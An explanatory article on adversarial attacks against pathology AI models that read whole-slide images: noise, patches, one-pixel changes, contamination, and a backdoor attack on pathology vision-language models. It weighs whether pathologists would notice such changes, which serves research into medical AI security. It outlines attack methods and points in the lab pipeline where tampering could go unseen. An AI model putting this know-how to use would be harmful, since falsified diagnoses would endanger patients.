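# Can pathologists see adversarial changes in whole-slide images?

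## What is a whole-slide image, and what is an adversarial change to one?

Pathologists diagnose cancer and many other diseases by examining thin slices of stained tissue, and for more than a century they have used a microscope. In a growing number of laboratories, a scanner now photographs the entire glass slide at high magnification, and the pathologist reads the resulting file, called a whole-slide image, on a monitor. Li (2026), in *Digital Pathology and Artificial Intelligence*, dates the first US approval of such a system for primary diagnosis to 2017. AI models can process the same file to find metastases, grade tumours or count dividing cells.

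An adversarial change is an alteration to an image, computed to make an AI model give a wrong result. Pathologists are a possible safeguard because they look at the same slide and might see that something is wrong. How reliable they are depends partly on the size of the image and partly on what the attacker changes and where.

### From glass to file

To make a slide, technicians fix a piece of tissue in formaldehyde, embed it in paraffin wax and cut it into sections 2 to 5 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) thick. The sections are almost transparent, so technicians stain them. The most common stain, haematoxylin and eosin, turns cell nuclei blue-purple and most of what surrounds them pink. *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) explains these steps for computer scientists and lists the marks each can leave, such as folds, air bubbles, ink and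 uneven colour. These marks can make parts of a scan look odd even when no one has tampered with it.

At a common diagnostic setting, each pixel of the scan covers a square of tissue about 0.25 µm wide. A piece of tissue 15 mm (15,000 µm) square therefore produces a scan of 60,000 × 60,000 pixels, or 3.6 billion. The overview of whole-slide imaging from DICOM, the standard for medical image files, takes 20 × 15 mm as typical, which gives 4.8 billion pixels. Each pixel normally holds three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue, and each number takes up 8 bits, or one byte. Uncompressed, the scan of the 15 mm square takes up 10.8 gigabytes.

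Laboratories rarely store that much. According to DICOM, lossless compression shrinks a slide by a factor of three to five, and JPEG, which discards some fine detail, shrinks it by a factor of 15 to 20, in most applications without any loss that matters for diagnosis. The pixel values stored by JPEG are approximations, and they change again whenever someone decompresses the file and re-saves it. In *Lossy DICOM conversion may affect AI performance*, Mayer, Fliedner and colleagues (2025) converted slides from a scanner maker's format to DICOM by decompressing and re-saving them. A pathologist and several scientists compared the two versions of a tile side by side on one monitor and found no difference, but AI models trained to tell the versions apart often succeeded. Even without an attacker, pixel values can evidently differ in ways that a model detects and a specialist does not.

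No monitor can display billions of pixels at once, so the file also contains copies of the scan at decreasing resolution. Together they form an image pyramid, with the original scan at the base. If each copy is half as wide as the one beneath it, the copies add about a third to the data (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on). A pathologist typically moves across the tissue at a coarse level, where one pixel spans 2.5 or 5 µm, and zooms in on places of interest. During the overview, the monitor displays one of the copies rather than the pixels the scanner recorded.

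To handle the size of a slide, developers of AI models cut it into small squares called tiles. For example, *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) uses tiles of 224 × 224 pixels at about 0.5 µm per pixel, so each tile covers a square of tissue 112 µm on a side. At that resolution, the 15 mm square yields about 18,000 tiles before software discards those that show only bare glass. A neural network processes each tile separately, and a further step combines the tiles into one result for the slide. This whole system is called a slide-level model.

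Models combine information from the tiles in different ways. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) drew 100 random tiles from each slide, scored each one and averaged the scores. Many newer models instead combine features, which are the numbers a network uses to describe a tile. An attention-based model gives each tile a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and sums the weighted features, so a few tiles can count for far more than the rest. GigaPath, which *CARE* (2026) uses for comparison, treats the slide as one very long sequence of tiles.

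### What the attacker adds

Let x stand for the pixel values of a tile and δ for the amounts that the attacker adds to them. The altered tile is then

x' = x + δ

and δ is the adversarial perturbation. The attacker wants a δ that leaves the tile looking much the same but changes the model's answer. Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, set this up for a model that sorts breast tissue tiles into tumour and non-tumour. They used the model's loss, a number that grows as its output moves away from the correct label. Their method, projected gradient descent, works out how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel value, moves all the values a little in the direction that raises the loss, trims δ back if it has exceeded a set limit, and starts again. It stops when the label has flipped with enough confidence or after a fixed number of rounds.

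Adversarial noise lowers a model's accuracy because of how the noise is computed. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) computed a single noise pattern that could be added to any tile. They tested it on foundation models, which are large networks that other pathology tools use to extract features. The pattern reduced the tissue-classification accuracy of the model they had optimised it on to 12.27%. It also reduced the accuracy of Virchow2, which they had not used to compute the pattern, from 97.23% to 25.52%. Random noise within the same limits had almost no effect on any of the models.

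What a reviewer might see depends on how the attacker limits δ, and three limits matter here.

- **L0** is the number of pixels that change at all, whatever the size of the change.
- **L∞** is the largest change to any single pixel value. An attacker who sets this limit at ε, the attack strength, may move every value in the tile, but none by more than ε.
- The **area** is the size of the region to which the attacker confines the changes.

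L0 and area are easy to confuse. If 1,024 pixels change in a tile of 224 × 224, they make up 2% of the tile however they are arranged. They could form a solid square of 32 × 32 pixels, or they could be scattered singly, in which case they would look like specks, if they were visible at all.

In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker replaces the pixels in a compact region, with no tight limit on how much each pixel may change. A sparse pixel perturbation also permits large changes, but it limits how many pixels change rather than where they are. The one-pixel attack is the extreme case. Dense noise changes nearly every pixel, but ε keeps each change small. The boundaries between these types are not sharp. Foote and colleagues consistently fooled their model by altering 20% of the pixels in a tile. This attack limits L0, the number of changed pixels, but still alters about 10,000 of them.

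### Attack strength, and what survives saving

Some researchers state ε on a scale from 0 to 1, and others use the 0 to 255 scale of stored pixel values. Multiplying by 255 converts the first to the second, so an ε of 0.1 allows each stored value to change by up to 25.5.

A stored slide holds only whole numbers, so very small changes are lost when it is saved. If an attacker adds 0.3 to a value of 180 and saves the result in 8 bits, 180.3 rounds back to 180. Any change smaller than half a step, about 0.002 on the 0–1 scale, disappears this way. The smallest difference a saved file can contain is one full step, about 0.004.

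| Change | ε, 0–1 scale | Steps of 0–255 | After rounding to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, "low" strength | 0.00025 | 0.06 | lost |
| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, "high" strength | 0.0015 | 0.38 | lost |
| Foote and colleagues, limit at which every attack still succeeded | 0.002 | 0.5 | on the edge |
| Wang and colleagues, universal noise pattern | 0.078 | 20 | kept |

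The steps given for Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues assume that their ε runs from 0 to 1. If it ran from 0 to 255, the changes would be even smaller, so rounding would remove them in either case. Their "high" setting cut one kidney-cancer model's performance from 0.960 to 0.429 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This is a real weakness of the model, but an attacker could not exploit it by adding the same noise to a slide and saving it in the ordinary way.

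Dense noise varies widely in strength. The pattern from Wang and colleagues is about fifty times stronger than the "high" setting, and both teams describe their noise as invisible to humans. Wang and colleagues base this on side-by-side images, and they add that the noise becomes noticeable as ε grows. JPEG compression is another hurdle besides rounding. It removes fine detail, which makes up much of this noise, so it may weaken even a pattern of several steps.

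### Three meanings of "detectable"

Claims that a change is undetectable run together at least three different things.

A change is *visible* if a reader can see it when looking at it. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues ran a very small test of this. They added noise to three tiles at 50 strengths (ε) between 0 and 0.5, and asked one medical doctor whether they could detect noise in each image. The estimated threshold was 0.19 for noise computed against one type of network and 0.13 for another, or roughly 48 and 33 steps if ε again runs from 0 to 1. The doctor knew what to look for and was looking directly at the images.

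A change is *noticed* if a reader finds it unprompted during ordinary work. For example, a pathologist who is searching a lymph node for metastases, and has heard nothing about tampering, notices a change if she stops at a small square whose colours do not belong in the tissue. A colleague who never zooms in on that corner of the slide does not notice the square, even though it is just as visible. A test on cropped tiles cannot measure noticing, because the reader does not have to search the whole slide to find the change.

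A change is *diagnosis-changing* if it makes the reader judge the tissue differently. Foote and colleagues tested this with one pathologist, who did not know the correct labels. They used 20 tumour tiles that the model had classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, and showed the pathologist the original and altered versions in two sets. The pathologist recognised tumour in 17 of the 20 originals in one set and 18 in the other, and in 18 of the altered versions in both sets, so the attack left the pathologist's judgement almost unchanged. But nobody asked whether the altered tiles looked strange, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the changes were visible and no evidence about whether the pathologist noticed them.

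None of these determines the others. A garish square on fat may be obvious but irrelevant to the diagnosis, and a skilfully painted nucleus could mislead a pathologist because it does not look added.

### Where the tampering happens

All of this assumes that the altered pixels reach the reviewer's screen, but they may not. In a digital laboratory, the scanner sends its files to an image management system, which Li describes as the central hub. The system stores the slides, links them to patient records and can supply both the pathologist's viewer and the AI tools. The image then travels to the monitor and the model by separate routes.

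If the attacker alters the stored file, the change occurs before both routes, so the reviewer has at least a chance of seeing it. That chance depends on which levels of the pyramid the attacker alters. DICOM stores each level separately, so an attacker who alters only the base and does not recompute the smaller copies leaves the overview unaltered. In principle, the attacker could also alter only the level from which the model takes its tiles, and the change would disappear as soon as the pathologist zoomed in to the level below.

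An attacker can also work between the file and the model. The software that prepares the tiles decodes the pixels, may resize them or adjust their colour, and passes the resulting numbers to the model. Anyone who controls that software can add δ to them. The viewer still displays the untouched file, so no reviewer, however skilled, can see even a large change. The only reason for suspicion would be an AI result that does not fit the tissue.

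Much of the published work resembles this second situation, because researchers usually add δ to a tile in the computer's memory and feed it straight to the model. The faintest attacks in the table can exist only in memory, because they depend on fractions of a step that an 8-bit file cannot store. They are invisible, but this reflects where the tampering happens more than the limits of anyone's eyesight.

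Wang and colleagues imagine an adversary who targets one patient. An adversary with an exact digital copy of the patient's tissue can compute noise for those specific tiles, and in the team's experiment such noise cut accuracy on them from 97.37% to zero. An adversary who knows only the type of tissue, or nothing at all, has to use a more general pattern. In *Model Fooling Attacks Against Medical Imaging*, Sipola, Puuska and Kokkonen (2020) say medicine is an attractive target because of the harm an attack could do, including wrong treatment, possibly deaths, and a loss of public trust in doctors. Money is another motive, since a diagnosis may decide an insurance payment or a place in a drug trial. The access controls and logs that Li recommends for image management systems would hinder an outsider more than an insider with permission to modify images.

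Sipola and colleagues survey attacks that are research exploits, and name no incident in a pathology department. Wang and colleagues, Foote and colleagues, and Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues all attacked models in their own experiments. This is weak evidence that no one has made an adversarial change to a real patient's slide, because a successful attack might pass for an ordinary error by the AI.

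## How large is an adversarial patch, and what does it look like on tissue?

Most patches that researchers have tested cover between 1% and 14% of the image a model receives. On a tissue tile, that ranges from the size of one nucleus to that of a small cluster of cells. An ordinary patch would probably stand out at high magnification, because its colours need not match the stain. Small pieces of real tissue from other patients also mislead models, but a pathologist who notices one may think nothing of it, because pathologists see such pieces on most working days and learn to disregard them.

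### How a patch works

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues replaced part of the image instead of keeping to the usual faint changes. They printed a patch as a sticker and laid it on a table beside a banana. Adding the sticker changed the network's output from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%.

To compute a patch p, the attacker looks for the one that maximises an average:

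p̂ = argmax_p E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here ŷ is the label the attacker wants, and A is the operation that pastes the patch into image x at location l after a transformation t, such as rotation or scaling. E is the average over many images, locations and transformations. Software pastes the patch somewhere at random, adjusts its pixels to raise the probability of ŷ, and repeats. The logarithm gives failures the most weight. A placement where the model gives ŷ a probability of 0.9 contributes about −0.1 to the average, and one where it gives 0.01 contributes about −4.6. This weighting favours a patch that works nearly everywhere over one that works perfectly on a few images.

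Brown and colleagues think the method exploits the way classifiers learn. A photograph may show several objects but has only one label, so the network has to find the most salient item, and the patch is more salient to it than any real object. A picture of a toaster, pasted in for comparison, worked much less well. Their patch had to be considerably larger than one made for a single image and a single location, so an attacker who already has the slide file could use a smaller one.

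### Why a small area tends to mean strong contrast

Suppose faint noise moves every value in a 224 × 224 tile by 4 steps out of 255, just enough to change the label. An attacker limited to a 50 × 50 square can alter only a twentieth as many pixels. If each pixel counted equally and its effect grew in proportion to the change, every value in the square would have to move about 80 steps, nearly a third of the full range. The true figure could be quite different, because real networks are more complicated and a good attacker picks a sensitive spot, but each pixel still has to contribute more when fewer can be changed. The attack's objective also has no term for how the patch looks to people. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), a survey, describes a similar trade-off between how easy a patch is to identify and how well it works.

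Attackers can make a patch less conspicuous. Brown and colleagues disguised one as a tie-dye peace sign, and it kept much of its effect. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, made patches even harder to notice in photographs of objects and faces. Their method puts the patch in an area that matters to the model and has a busy texture, where people are poor at seeing changes. It then shifts the red, green and blue values of each pixel by equal amounts to preserve the base colour.

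Twenty-eight people looked at pairs of images and said which one, if either, was adversarial. They identified the disguised patch in 4.2% of cases and a comparison patch in 94.5%, even though ε limited every change in the comparison patch to 16 steps and the disguised patch had no such limit. Evidently the size of a change does not determine whether people see it. The 4.2% is more impressive because all the participants had a background in machine learning and could compare the two images directly.

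The disguised patches were large, at 84 × 84 pixels or 14% of the image, and the method works less well at smaller sizes. Dutta and Zhang did not try it on tissue. Stained tissue has a lot of texture, which should help an attacker hide a patch, but pathologists are experienced at reading that texture and may notice the change.

### A patch designed for tissue

Researchers began studying patch attacks later in pathology than in other areas of medical imaging. When Sipola and colleagues surveyed medical imaging in 2020, their only medical example covered photographs of the retina, chest X-rays and skin images.

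Kumar, Sharma and Narayan (2024), in *Attacking CNNs in Histopathology with SNAP*, attacked a ResNet50, a common type of image network, that they had trained to find metastases in lymph node tissue. SNAP stands for "sporadic and naturalistic adversarial patches". Instead of one square, the attack scatters several small pieces across the tile:

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

The mask m is 1 inside the pieces and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the pieces replace the tissue they cover and leave the rest unchanged. Kumar and colleagues gave the pieces the outlines of cells and restricted them to colours found in the images. They started the optimisation from the median colour, a pink, and trained all the pieces together.

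Kumar and colleagues report that SNAP lowered the model's accuracy from 96.28% to 69.0%, a drop of 27 percentage points (which they give as 27%). The 96.28% is accuracy on the training images. On the validation images, the model scored only 89.35% before any attack, so it is uncertain how much the attack would lower accuracy on unfamiliar tissue. The attack tries to make the model answer "no metastasis", so most healthy tiles are still classified correctly and the added errors fall on the tumour tiles. If half the tiles contained tumour (the paper does not give the split), a 27-point drop would mean that the model missed more than half of the tumour tiles.

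No one, pathologist or otherwise, judged the altered tiles, and "naturalistic" is Kumar and colleagues' own description. But cell-shaped pink spots might look wrong to someone who knows the tissue, because a lymph node consists largely of tightly packed blue-purple nuclei, and pink is the colour of the material around them.

The two-page abstract by Kumar and colleagues gives neither the size of the patches nor the width of tissue that each pixel covers. The tiles measured 64 × 64 pixels, which would be 16 µm across at 0.25 µm per pixel and 64 µm at 1 µm per pixel. A tile could therefore hold anywhere from a handful of lymphocytes to several dozen. Kumar and colleagues then enlarged the tiles to 224 × 224, so each original pixel became a block about 3.5 pixels wide. If they added the patches after this step, as seems likely, an attacker could not write the patches' finest detail back into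 the stored slide.

SNAP seems to have had no direct successor in pathology. Wang and colleagues spread faint noise over the whole tile instead. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) combines a 24 × 24 pixel square in the bottom-left corner with noise of up to 8 steps, but it is a backdoor attack, in which the attacker interferes while someone is adapting the model to a new task. The model then works normally until it receives an image with the square and the noise, when it gives the answer the attacker chose. Across two pathology models and three tissue datasets, it gave that answer for between 82% and 98% of the altered images.

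An attacker who can train the model to respond to a square has less need for garish colours. Khan and colleagues kept the square fixed and optimised only the noise and the model's text prompt. They call the noise imperceptible but don't claim this for the square, and they report no test with human readers.

### From pixels to micrometres

The area of tissue a patch covers depends on the resolution at which the model takes its tiles. The table treats each patch as if it were pasted pixel for pixel into a tissue tile, although most of these patches were made for photographs. The 10-pixel and 50-pixel sizes come from *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025), which tested ready-made patches at every second position in 50,000 photographs. Kumar and colleagues put the usual size of a single patch at 5% to 10% of the image.

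As a rough guide, a lymphocyte's nucleus is about 7 µm wide, and a tumour cell's is often 10 to 20 µm. A cluster of about ten cells might span 50 µm, and many glands are 100 µm wide or more.

| Patch | Width in pixels | At 0.25 µm per pixel | At 0.5 µm per pixel | Comparable structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* | 10 | 2.5 µm | 5 µm | part of a nucleus |
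| Khan and colleagues | 24 | 6 µm | 12 µm | one nucleus |
| Largest in the benchmark, or 5% of a 224 × 224 tile | 50 | 12.5 µm | 25 µm | a large nucleus, or a few small cells |
| 10% of a 224 × 224 tile | 71 | 18 µm | 35 µm | a large cell, or a small group |
| Dutta and Zhang | 84 | 21 µm | 42 µm | a small cluster of cells |
| A whole tile | 224 | 56 µm | 112 µm | a cluster of cells, or a small gland |

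All of the patches are smaller than a typical gland. Even the 84-pixel patch would cover only about 0.002 mm² at the coarser resolution. A pathologist would have to zoom in nearly to the level of individual cells to see what any of them contains.

### Stray tissue, the natural counterpart

A dirty instrument, or a water bath that wasn't cleaned between samples, can leave a piece of another patient's tissue on a slide. Such contaminants occur on up to 3% of slides and measure 1 mm² on average, according to laboratory surveys cited in *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models* (Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues, 2023; final version in *Modern Pathology*, 2024).

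Irmakci and colleagues trained four slide-level models. On placenta slides, one detected diseased blood vessels, one estimated the length of the pregnancy, and one classified lesions. The fourth detected prostate cancer in needle biopsies. The team cut tiles from slides of other material, such as bladder, colon, skin and blood, and added the features of these tiles to those of the patient's slide, leaving the patient's own tiles unchanged. This is much like pasting foreign tissue onto an empty part of the glass.

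All four models got worse with at least one contaminant:

- **Blood vessels.** One tile of prostate for every 100 of placenta lowered balanced accuracy, on which 0.5 is chance, from 0.74 to 0.69. Ten per 100 brought it almost to chance.
- **Length of pregnancy.** Bladder tissue raised the average error from under 1.7 weeks to about 2.4. The paper's abstract says this took 10% bladder, and its results section says 5%.
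- **Lesions.** Blood led the model to report clots that were not there. At 20% blood, the number of slides wrongly given this label rose from 4 to about 26.
- **Prostate cancer.** The unaltered biopsies produced 20 false positives in 314. With 10% bladder tissue there were about 51.

Because the models use attention, any weight they give a contaminant reduces the weight on the patient's tissue. Contaminants often received more weight per tile than the relevant tissue.

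Irmakci and colleagues picked the ten bladder tiles to which the prostate model gave the most weight and added them to every biopsy, which produced 306 false positives in 316. They put the tiles' combined area at 0.033 mm², but their stated settings, 224 × 224 pixels per tile at half the scanner's full resolution, imply about 0.14 mm². Both figures are well below the size of an average contaminant. They stress that contamination, unlike an attack, requires no access to the model. This is true of the randomly chosen tiles, but selecting these ten required the model's attention weights. An attacker could easily use the same method to build an attack entirely from real tissue, which would have no strange colours to reveal it.

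Irmakci and colleagues say that trained observers ignore contaminants, but they did not measure this. They added features rather than pixels, so they produced no altered slide for anyone to read. They point out that US pathology residents must learn to identify stray tissue, and that only one of 276 misdiagnosis lawsuits in a review involved it. Few errors lead to lawsuits, so the review is weak evidence. Some contaminants could also mislead human readers. In the surveys, 12.7% of contaminants appeared to be tumour, and reviewers judged 0.4% to carry a high risk of causing a misdiagnosis.

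### Seeing a foreign region and suspecting tampering

According to Northwestern University's *When lab-trained AI meets the real world, ‘mistakes can happen’* (2024), a pathologist who reads 80 to 100 slides a day can expect two or three with contaminants. That is several hundred a year, presumably all accidental, so she is used to assuming a foreign fragment is an accident and ignoring it. This is safe for her own diagnosis, because she can still read the patient's tissue. But she won't know to correct the AI result unless she also knows that the fragment may have changed it.

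Pathologists are also used to seeing writing on slides. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues studied how such writing affects vision-language models, which process images and text together. The EKFZ for Digital Health, a Dresden research centre involved in the work, reports that text within an image can impair the models' judgement.

Pathologists' experience with stray tissue is weak evidence of whether they would find a patch, because the average contaminant covers more than 500 times the area of the 84-pixel patch at 0.5 µm per pixel. Contaminants are also real tissue, with irregular edges and ordinary staining, so a pathologist who did find a bright square with perfectly straight sides would be very unlikely to mistake it for stray bladder tissue. She might instead blame the scanner or a damaged file. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), which proposes a defence against patches,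 notes that patches on medical images can resemble scanner defects.

That mistake could lead her to ask the laboratory to scan the glass again. The new file would not contain the patch, so the attack would fail even though no one had suspected it. A disguised patch or a piece of real tissue would give her less reason to ask for a new scan. No experiment has shown pathologists these cases, so the claim that they would see a foreign region without suspecting tampering is inferred from their training and routine. The claim seems well founded for stray tissue, but much less so for a garish square. Brown and colleagues similarly suggested in 2017 that people might notice one of their stickers and take it for art.

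## How few changed pixels are enough, and do they stand out?

Changing one pixel in a small tile of breast tissue made a model overlook a dividing cell in nearly two thirds of the tiles that one team attacked. Most of those pixels were bright yellow, a colour the usual stain does not produce. When the team made the pixels blend in, most of the effect disappeared. The team did not test whether anyone could see either kind of pixel.

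### A search over five numbers

Changing one pixel means choosing five numbers, two for its position and three for its new red, green and blue values. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) searched for the five numbers that change the model's output the most in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*.

An image of 32 × 32 pixels has 1,024 positions, and each pixel can take about 16.8 million colours, which makes about 17 billion possible one-pixel changes. Su and colleagues could not try them all, so they used a search method called differential evolution. It starts with 400 random guesses and makes new ones by combining existing guesses, typically by shifting one by a fraction of the difference between two others. A new guess replaces an old one if the model's response suits the attacker better. The search runs for at most 100 rounds, so it tries at most about 40,000 changes.

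Differential evolution needs only the score that the model returns, whereas Foote and colleagues' method needs access to the model's inner workings. An attacker could therefore use differential evolution against an online service, if the service answered thousands of queries about nearly identical images.

One changed pixel can matter because each layer of a network combines values from neighbouring positions. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) found that the change spreads as it passes through the layers, and that pixels next to a successful one tend to be vulnerable too. Success still depends on the pixel's position. In *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021), one changed pixel fooled a network on 43.4% of small photographs. The rate was 41.6% when the pixel had to lie on the object in the photograph, but only 18.2% when it had to lie in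 the background. On a tissue tile, the best place to change a pixel is therefore probably on or near the cell that the model is classifying.

### How much does image size protect?

Su and colleagues found that changing one pixel was enough to change the label of 68.36% of small photographs from CIFAR-10, averaged over three networks, and 16.04% of ImageNet photographs resized to 227 × 227 pixels. One pixel is about 0.1% of the small image and 0.002% of the larger one, so larger images seem somewhat harder to attack this way. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the lower ImageNet rate partly to image size.

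The two tests differed in more than image size, though. Su and colleagues used a different network for the larger photographs, which belong to a thousand classes instead of ten, and the attack had the same number of guesses to search fifty times as many positions. The small photographs came from an altered version of CIFAR-10, in which some images are blurred or already contain stray bad pixels. In a more restricted attack on the original images, changing one pixel worked for only 22.6% to 35.2% of them, depending on the network.

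### Hiding a dividing cell, and inventing one

Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020), in *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, tried the method on pathology images. They took tiles from TUPAC16, a set of 500 breast cancer slides assembled for a 2016 competition. They attacked a publicly available IBM detector that scores each 64 × 64 pixel tile from 0 to 1 for the presence of a mitosis, a dividing cell. Pathologists count mitoses when they grade a tumour, so the detector helps with one part of grading and does not diagnose cancer.

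The team kept only tiles that the detector classified correctly and confidently, with scores of at least 0.9 for tiles with a mitosis and at most 0.1 for normal ones. They attacked 5,343 mitosis tiles and 80,725 normal tiles in five days of computing.

Korpihalkola and colleagues' search stops when all its guesses produce nearly the same score. On 1,594 of the mitosis tiles, it stopped immediately because the 200 random pixels it started with barely affected the detector. It continued on the other 3,749 and pushed the score below 0.5 on 3,407 of them. They report this as 91%, the share of the searches that continued, but it is 64% of all the mitosis tiles.

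The choice of denominator matters even more when the aim was to make a normal tile look like a mitosis. The search stopped at once on 80,520 of the 80,725 tiles and continued on the other 205. It pushed the score above 0.5 on 173 tiles, which is 84% of those 205 but only 0.2% of all 80,725.

An attacker cannot know in advance whether the search will start to make progress on a particular tile, so the success rate across all tiles is the better guide to the chance of success. Counting only the tiles where the search makes progress overstates that chance. The 205 normal tiles where the search did so were also unusual. Even their lowest score before the attack, 0.0036, is higher than 95% of the scores in a random sample of normal tiles that the team drew later. The search made progress only on normal tiles that the detector already rated slightly more likely than most to contain a mitosis.

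The 64% is the figure to quote, though the true figure could be higher, because a failed search doesn't prove that no pixel would have worked. Morshed and colleagues instead repeat the 91%. In one table they put it beside the full 5,343 and 80,725 tiles, and in another beside a total of 4,620, the number of tiles in the team's later study, where most of the attacks failed.

The attack succeeded about 300 times as often in one direction as in the other, even though the detector, tile size and number of changed pixels were the same, so image size can't explain the difference. Korpihalkola and colleagues suspect that the detector has learned to look for large dark blobs. If so, changing one pixel may be enough to disrupt a blob but cannot create one.

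### Yellow pixels, and an attempt to hide them

In 2,214 of the 3,749 longer searches on mitosis tiles, the best pixel was pure yellow, with red and green at 255 and blue at 0. Most of the others were close to pure yellow. Both colours of the usual stain contain plenty of blue, so a pure yellow pixel inside a nucleus contrasts sharply with its surroundings. Korpihalkola and colleagues call the pixels "somewhat prominent" and think they would be easy to detect. They add that an attacker could insert the pixel just before the analysis, out of the pathologist's sight.

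The team then tried to make the pixel less conspicuous. Korpihalkola, Sipola and Kokkonen (2021), in *Color-optimized one-pixel attack against digital pathology images*, gave every candidate pixel a colour-difference score:

h = √( [ (r − r̄)² + (g − ḡ)² + (b − b̄)² ] / 3 )

Here r, g and b are the pixel's colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, and r̄, ḡ and b̄ are the averages of the eight pixels around it. A score of 0 means that the pixel matches the average of its neighbours exactly, and a score of 1 is the difference between black and white. To hide a mitosis, the search looks for the pixel with the lowest value of

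f = 0.6 × (mitosis score) + 0.4 × h

Suppose the pixels around the chosen spot average 100 for red, 60 for green and 140 for blue, a dull purple. A pure yellow pixel has an h of about 0.65, and a brown one (100, 100, 0) has an h of about 0.33. If the yellow pixel lowered the mitosis score to 0.10 and the brown one only to 0.25, f would be 0.32 for yellow and 0.28 for brown. The search would choose brown, even though yellow lowers the mitosis score more.

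The most successful pixels in the experiment were brown, with red and green around 100 and blue near zero. This is the same hue as the earlier yellow, only darker. The lack of blue may help mislead the detector, and if so, it limits how well any effective pixel can blend into purple tissue.

Making the changed pixels blend in greatly weakened the attack. The median score of the 1,771 mitosis tiles fell only from 0.98 to 0.94. Their 10th percentile score after the attack was about 0.12 and their 20th was 0.67, so between 10% and 20% of them fell below the 0.5 threshold. None of the 2,849 normal tiles rose above it, and their highest score was 0.43.

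| Attack on 64 × 64 tiles | Tiles attacked | Crossed 0.5 | Share of all tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a mitosis, any colour | 5,343 | 3,407 | 64% |
| Hide a mitosis, colour-matched | 1,771 | not reported | between 10% and 20% |
| Invent a mitosis, any colour | 80,725 | 173 | 0.2% |
| Invent a mitosis, colour-matched | 2,849 | 0 | 0% |

The second search also used more guesses in each round but fewer rounds, so the colour score may not account for the whole drop. Korpihalkola and colleagues say that the two aims conflict.

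### Would anyone see the pixel?

According to the abstract of the second study, it is "infeasible or at least cumbersome" for a human to see the change. The paper's conclusion is more cautious, stating that the pixel might go unnoticed if someone assessed the image quickly. Neither study tested whether viewers could see its changes. The second team chose the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 partly because the resulting pixels looked best hidden to them, and they circled the altered pixel in their figures to help readers find it.

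The score h is a reasonable start but a poor substitute for a test with people. At the edge of a nucleus, some of the eight neighbours are dark and others are pale, so their average may be a colour that none of them has. A pixel of that colour would have an h of 0 and might still stand out. The score also weights red, green and blue equally, although human vision is much more sensitive to differences in green than in blue. In the attempts to cause a false detection of mitosis, the search mostly produced black pixels close to other dark ones, and Korpihalkola and colleagues concede that in their example the surroundings make the pixel noticeable.

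*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared other simple measures of visibility with human judgement in a behavioural study, including the number of changed pixels (L0) and the largest change to any value (L∞). None of them matched what people perceived, and neither did more elaborate measures of the similarity between two images. Even so, 27 of the 32 papers it surveyed, each with over 100 citations, relied on measures from the L0 and L∞ family.

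Tests with photographs suggest that a changed pixel can be easy to see. For *GreedyFool* (2020), 60 people rated how similar CIFAR-10 photographs were to versions altered by three attacks that change individual pixels. The one-pixel attack, which took the least account of human vision, produced the most noticeable changes in most image classes. Morshed and colleagues describe one-pixel changes as imperceptible, but list a human detection rate of 81% for one variant on CIFAR-10.

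These results probably overstate how visible the pixel would be on tissue. A photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has to be enlarged for viewing, which turns each pixel into a sizeable block. The people in the *GreedyFool* test could also compare the altered image with the original, whereas a pathologist normally has no unaltered copy of the slide.

### From one pixel to a hundred

An attacker who changes several pixels can make each change less conspicuous. Su and colleagues tried this in *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018), using a search that also had to keep the distortion low. The attack succeeded on 61% to 78% of CIFAR-10 photographs, depending on the network. They reported that few or none of the changed pixels are noticeable, a judgement also based on looking at examples. Korpihalkola and colleagues later adapted the idea of limiting distortion for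 tissue images.

SparseFool, published in 2019, used the model's inner workings to reduce the number of changed pixels. It treats the boundary between two labels as flat near the image and looks for a sparse change that crosses it. Foote and colleagues' attack altered 20% of a tile's pixels, so it is much closer to dense noise.

Researchers now usually fix the number of pixels in advance and measure how many images the model still classifies correctly after the attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) does this with a search that also needs access to the model's inner workings. Each step swaps some of the changed pixels for others and keeps the swap only if it moves the model closer to a wrong answer. The results below are for photographs.

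| Network | Pixels changed | Share of the image | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 32 × 32 | 5 | 0.5% | 6.0% |
| Standard, 32 × 32 | 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Trained to resist sparse attacks, 32 × 32 | 20 | 2% | 58.0% |
| Standard, 224 × 224 | 20 | 0.04% | 17.2% |
| Standard, 224 × 224 | 50 | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| Standard, 224 × 224 | 100 | 0.2% | 0.9% |

A larger image protects a standard network much less than the one-pixel results suggest. Changing fifty pixels, a thousandth of the image, leaves the network correct on only 3.3% of the larger photographs. The attacker has to change more pixels than on a small photograph, but a much smaller share of the image. Pathology models often take tiles of 224 × 224 pixels, so they may be similarly vulnerable, though the study included no tissue. Training against sparse attacks helps a great deal, as the 58.0% result shows.

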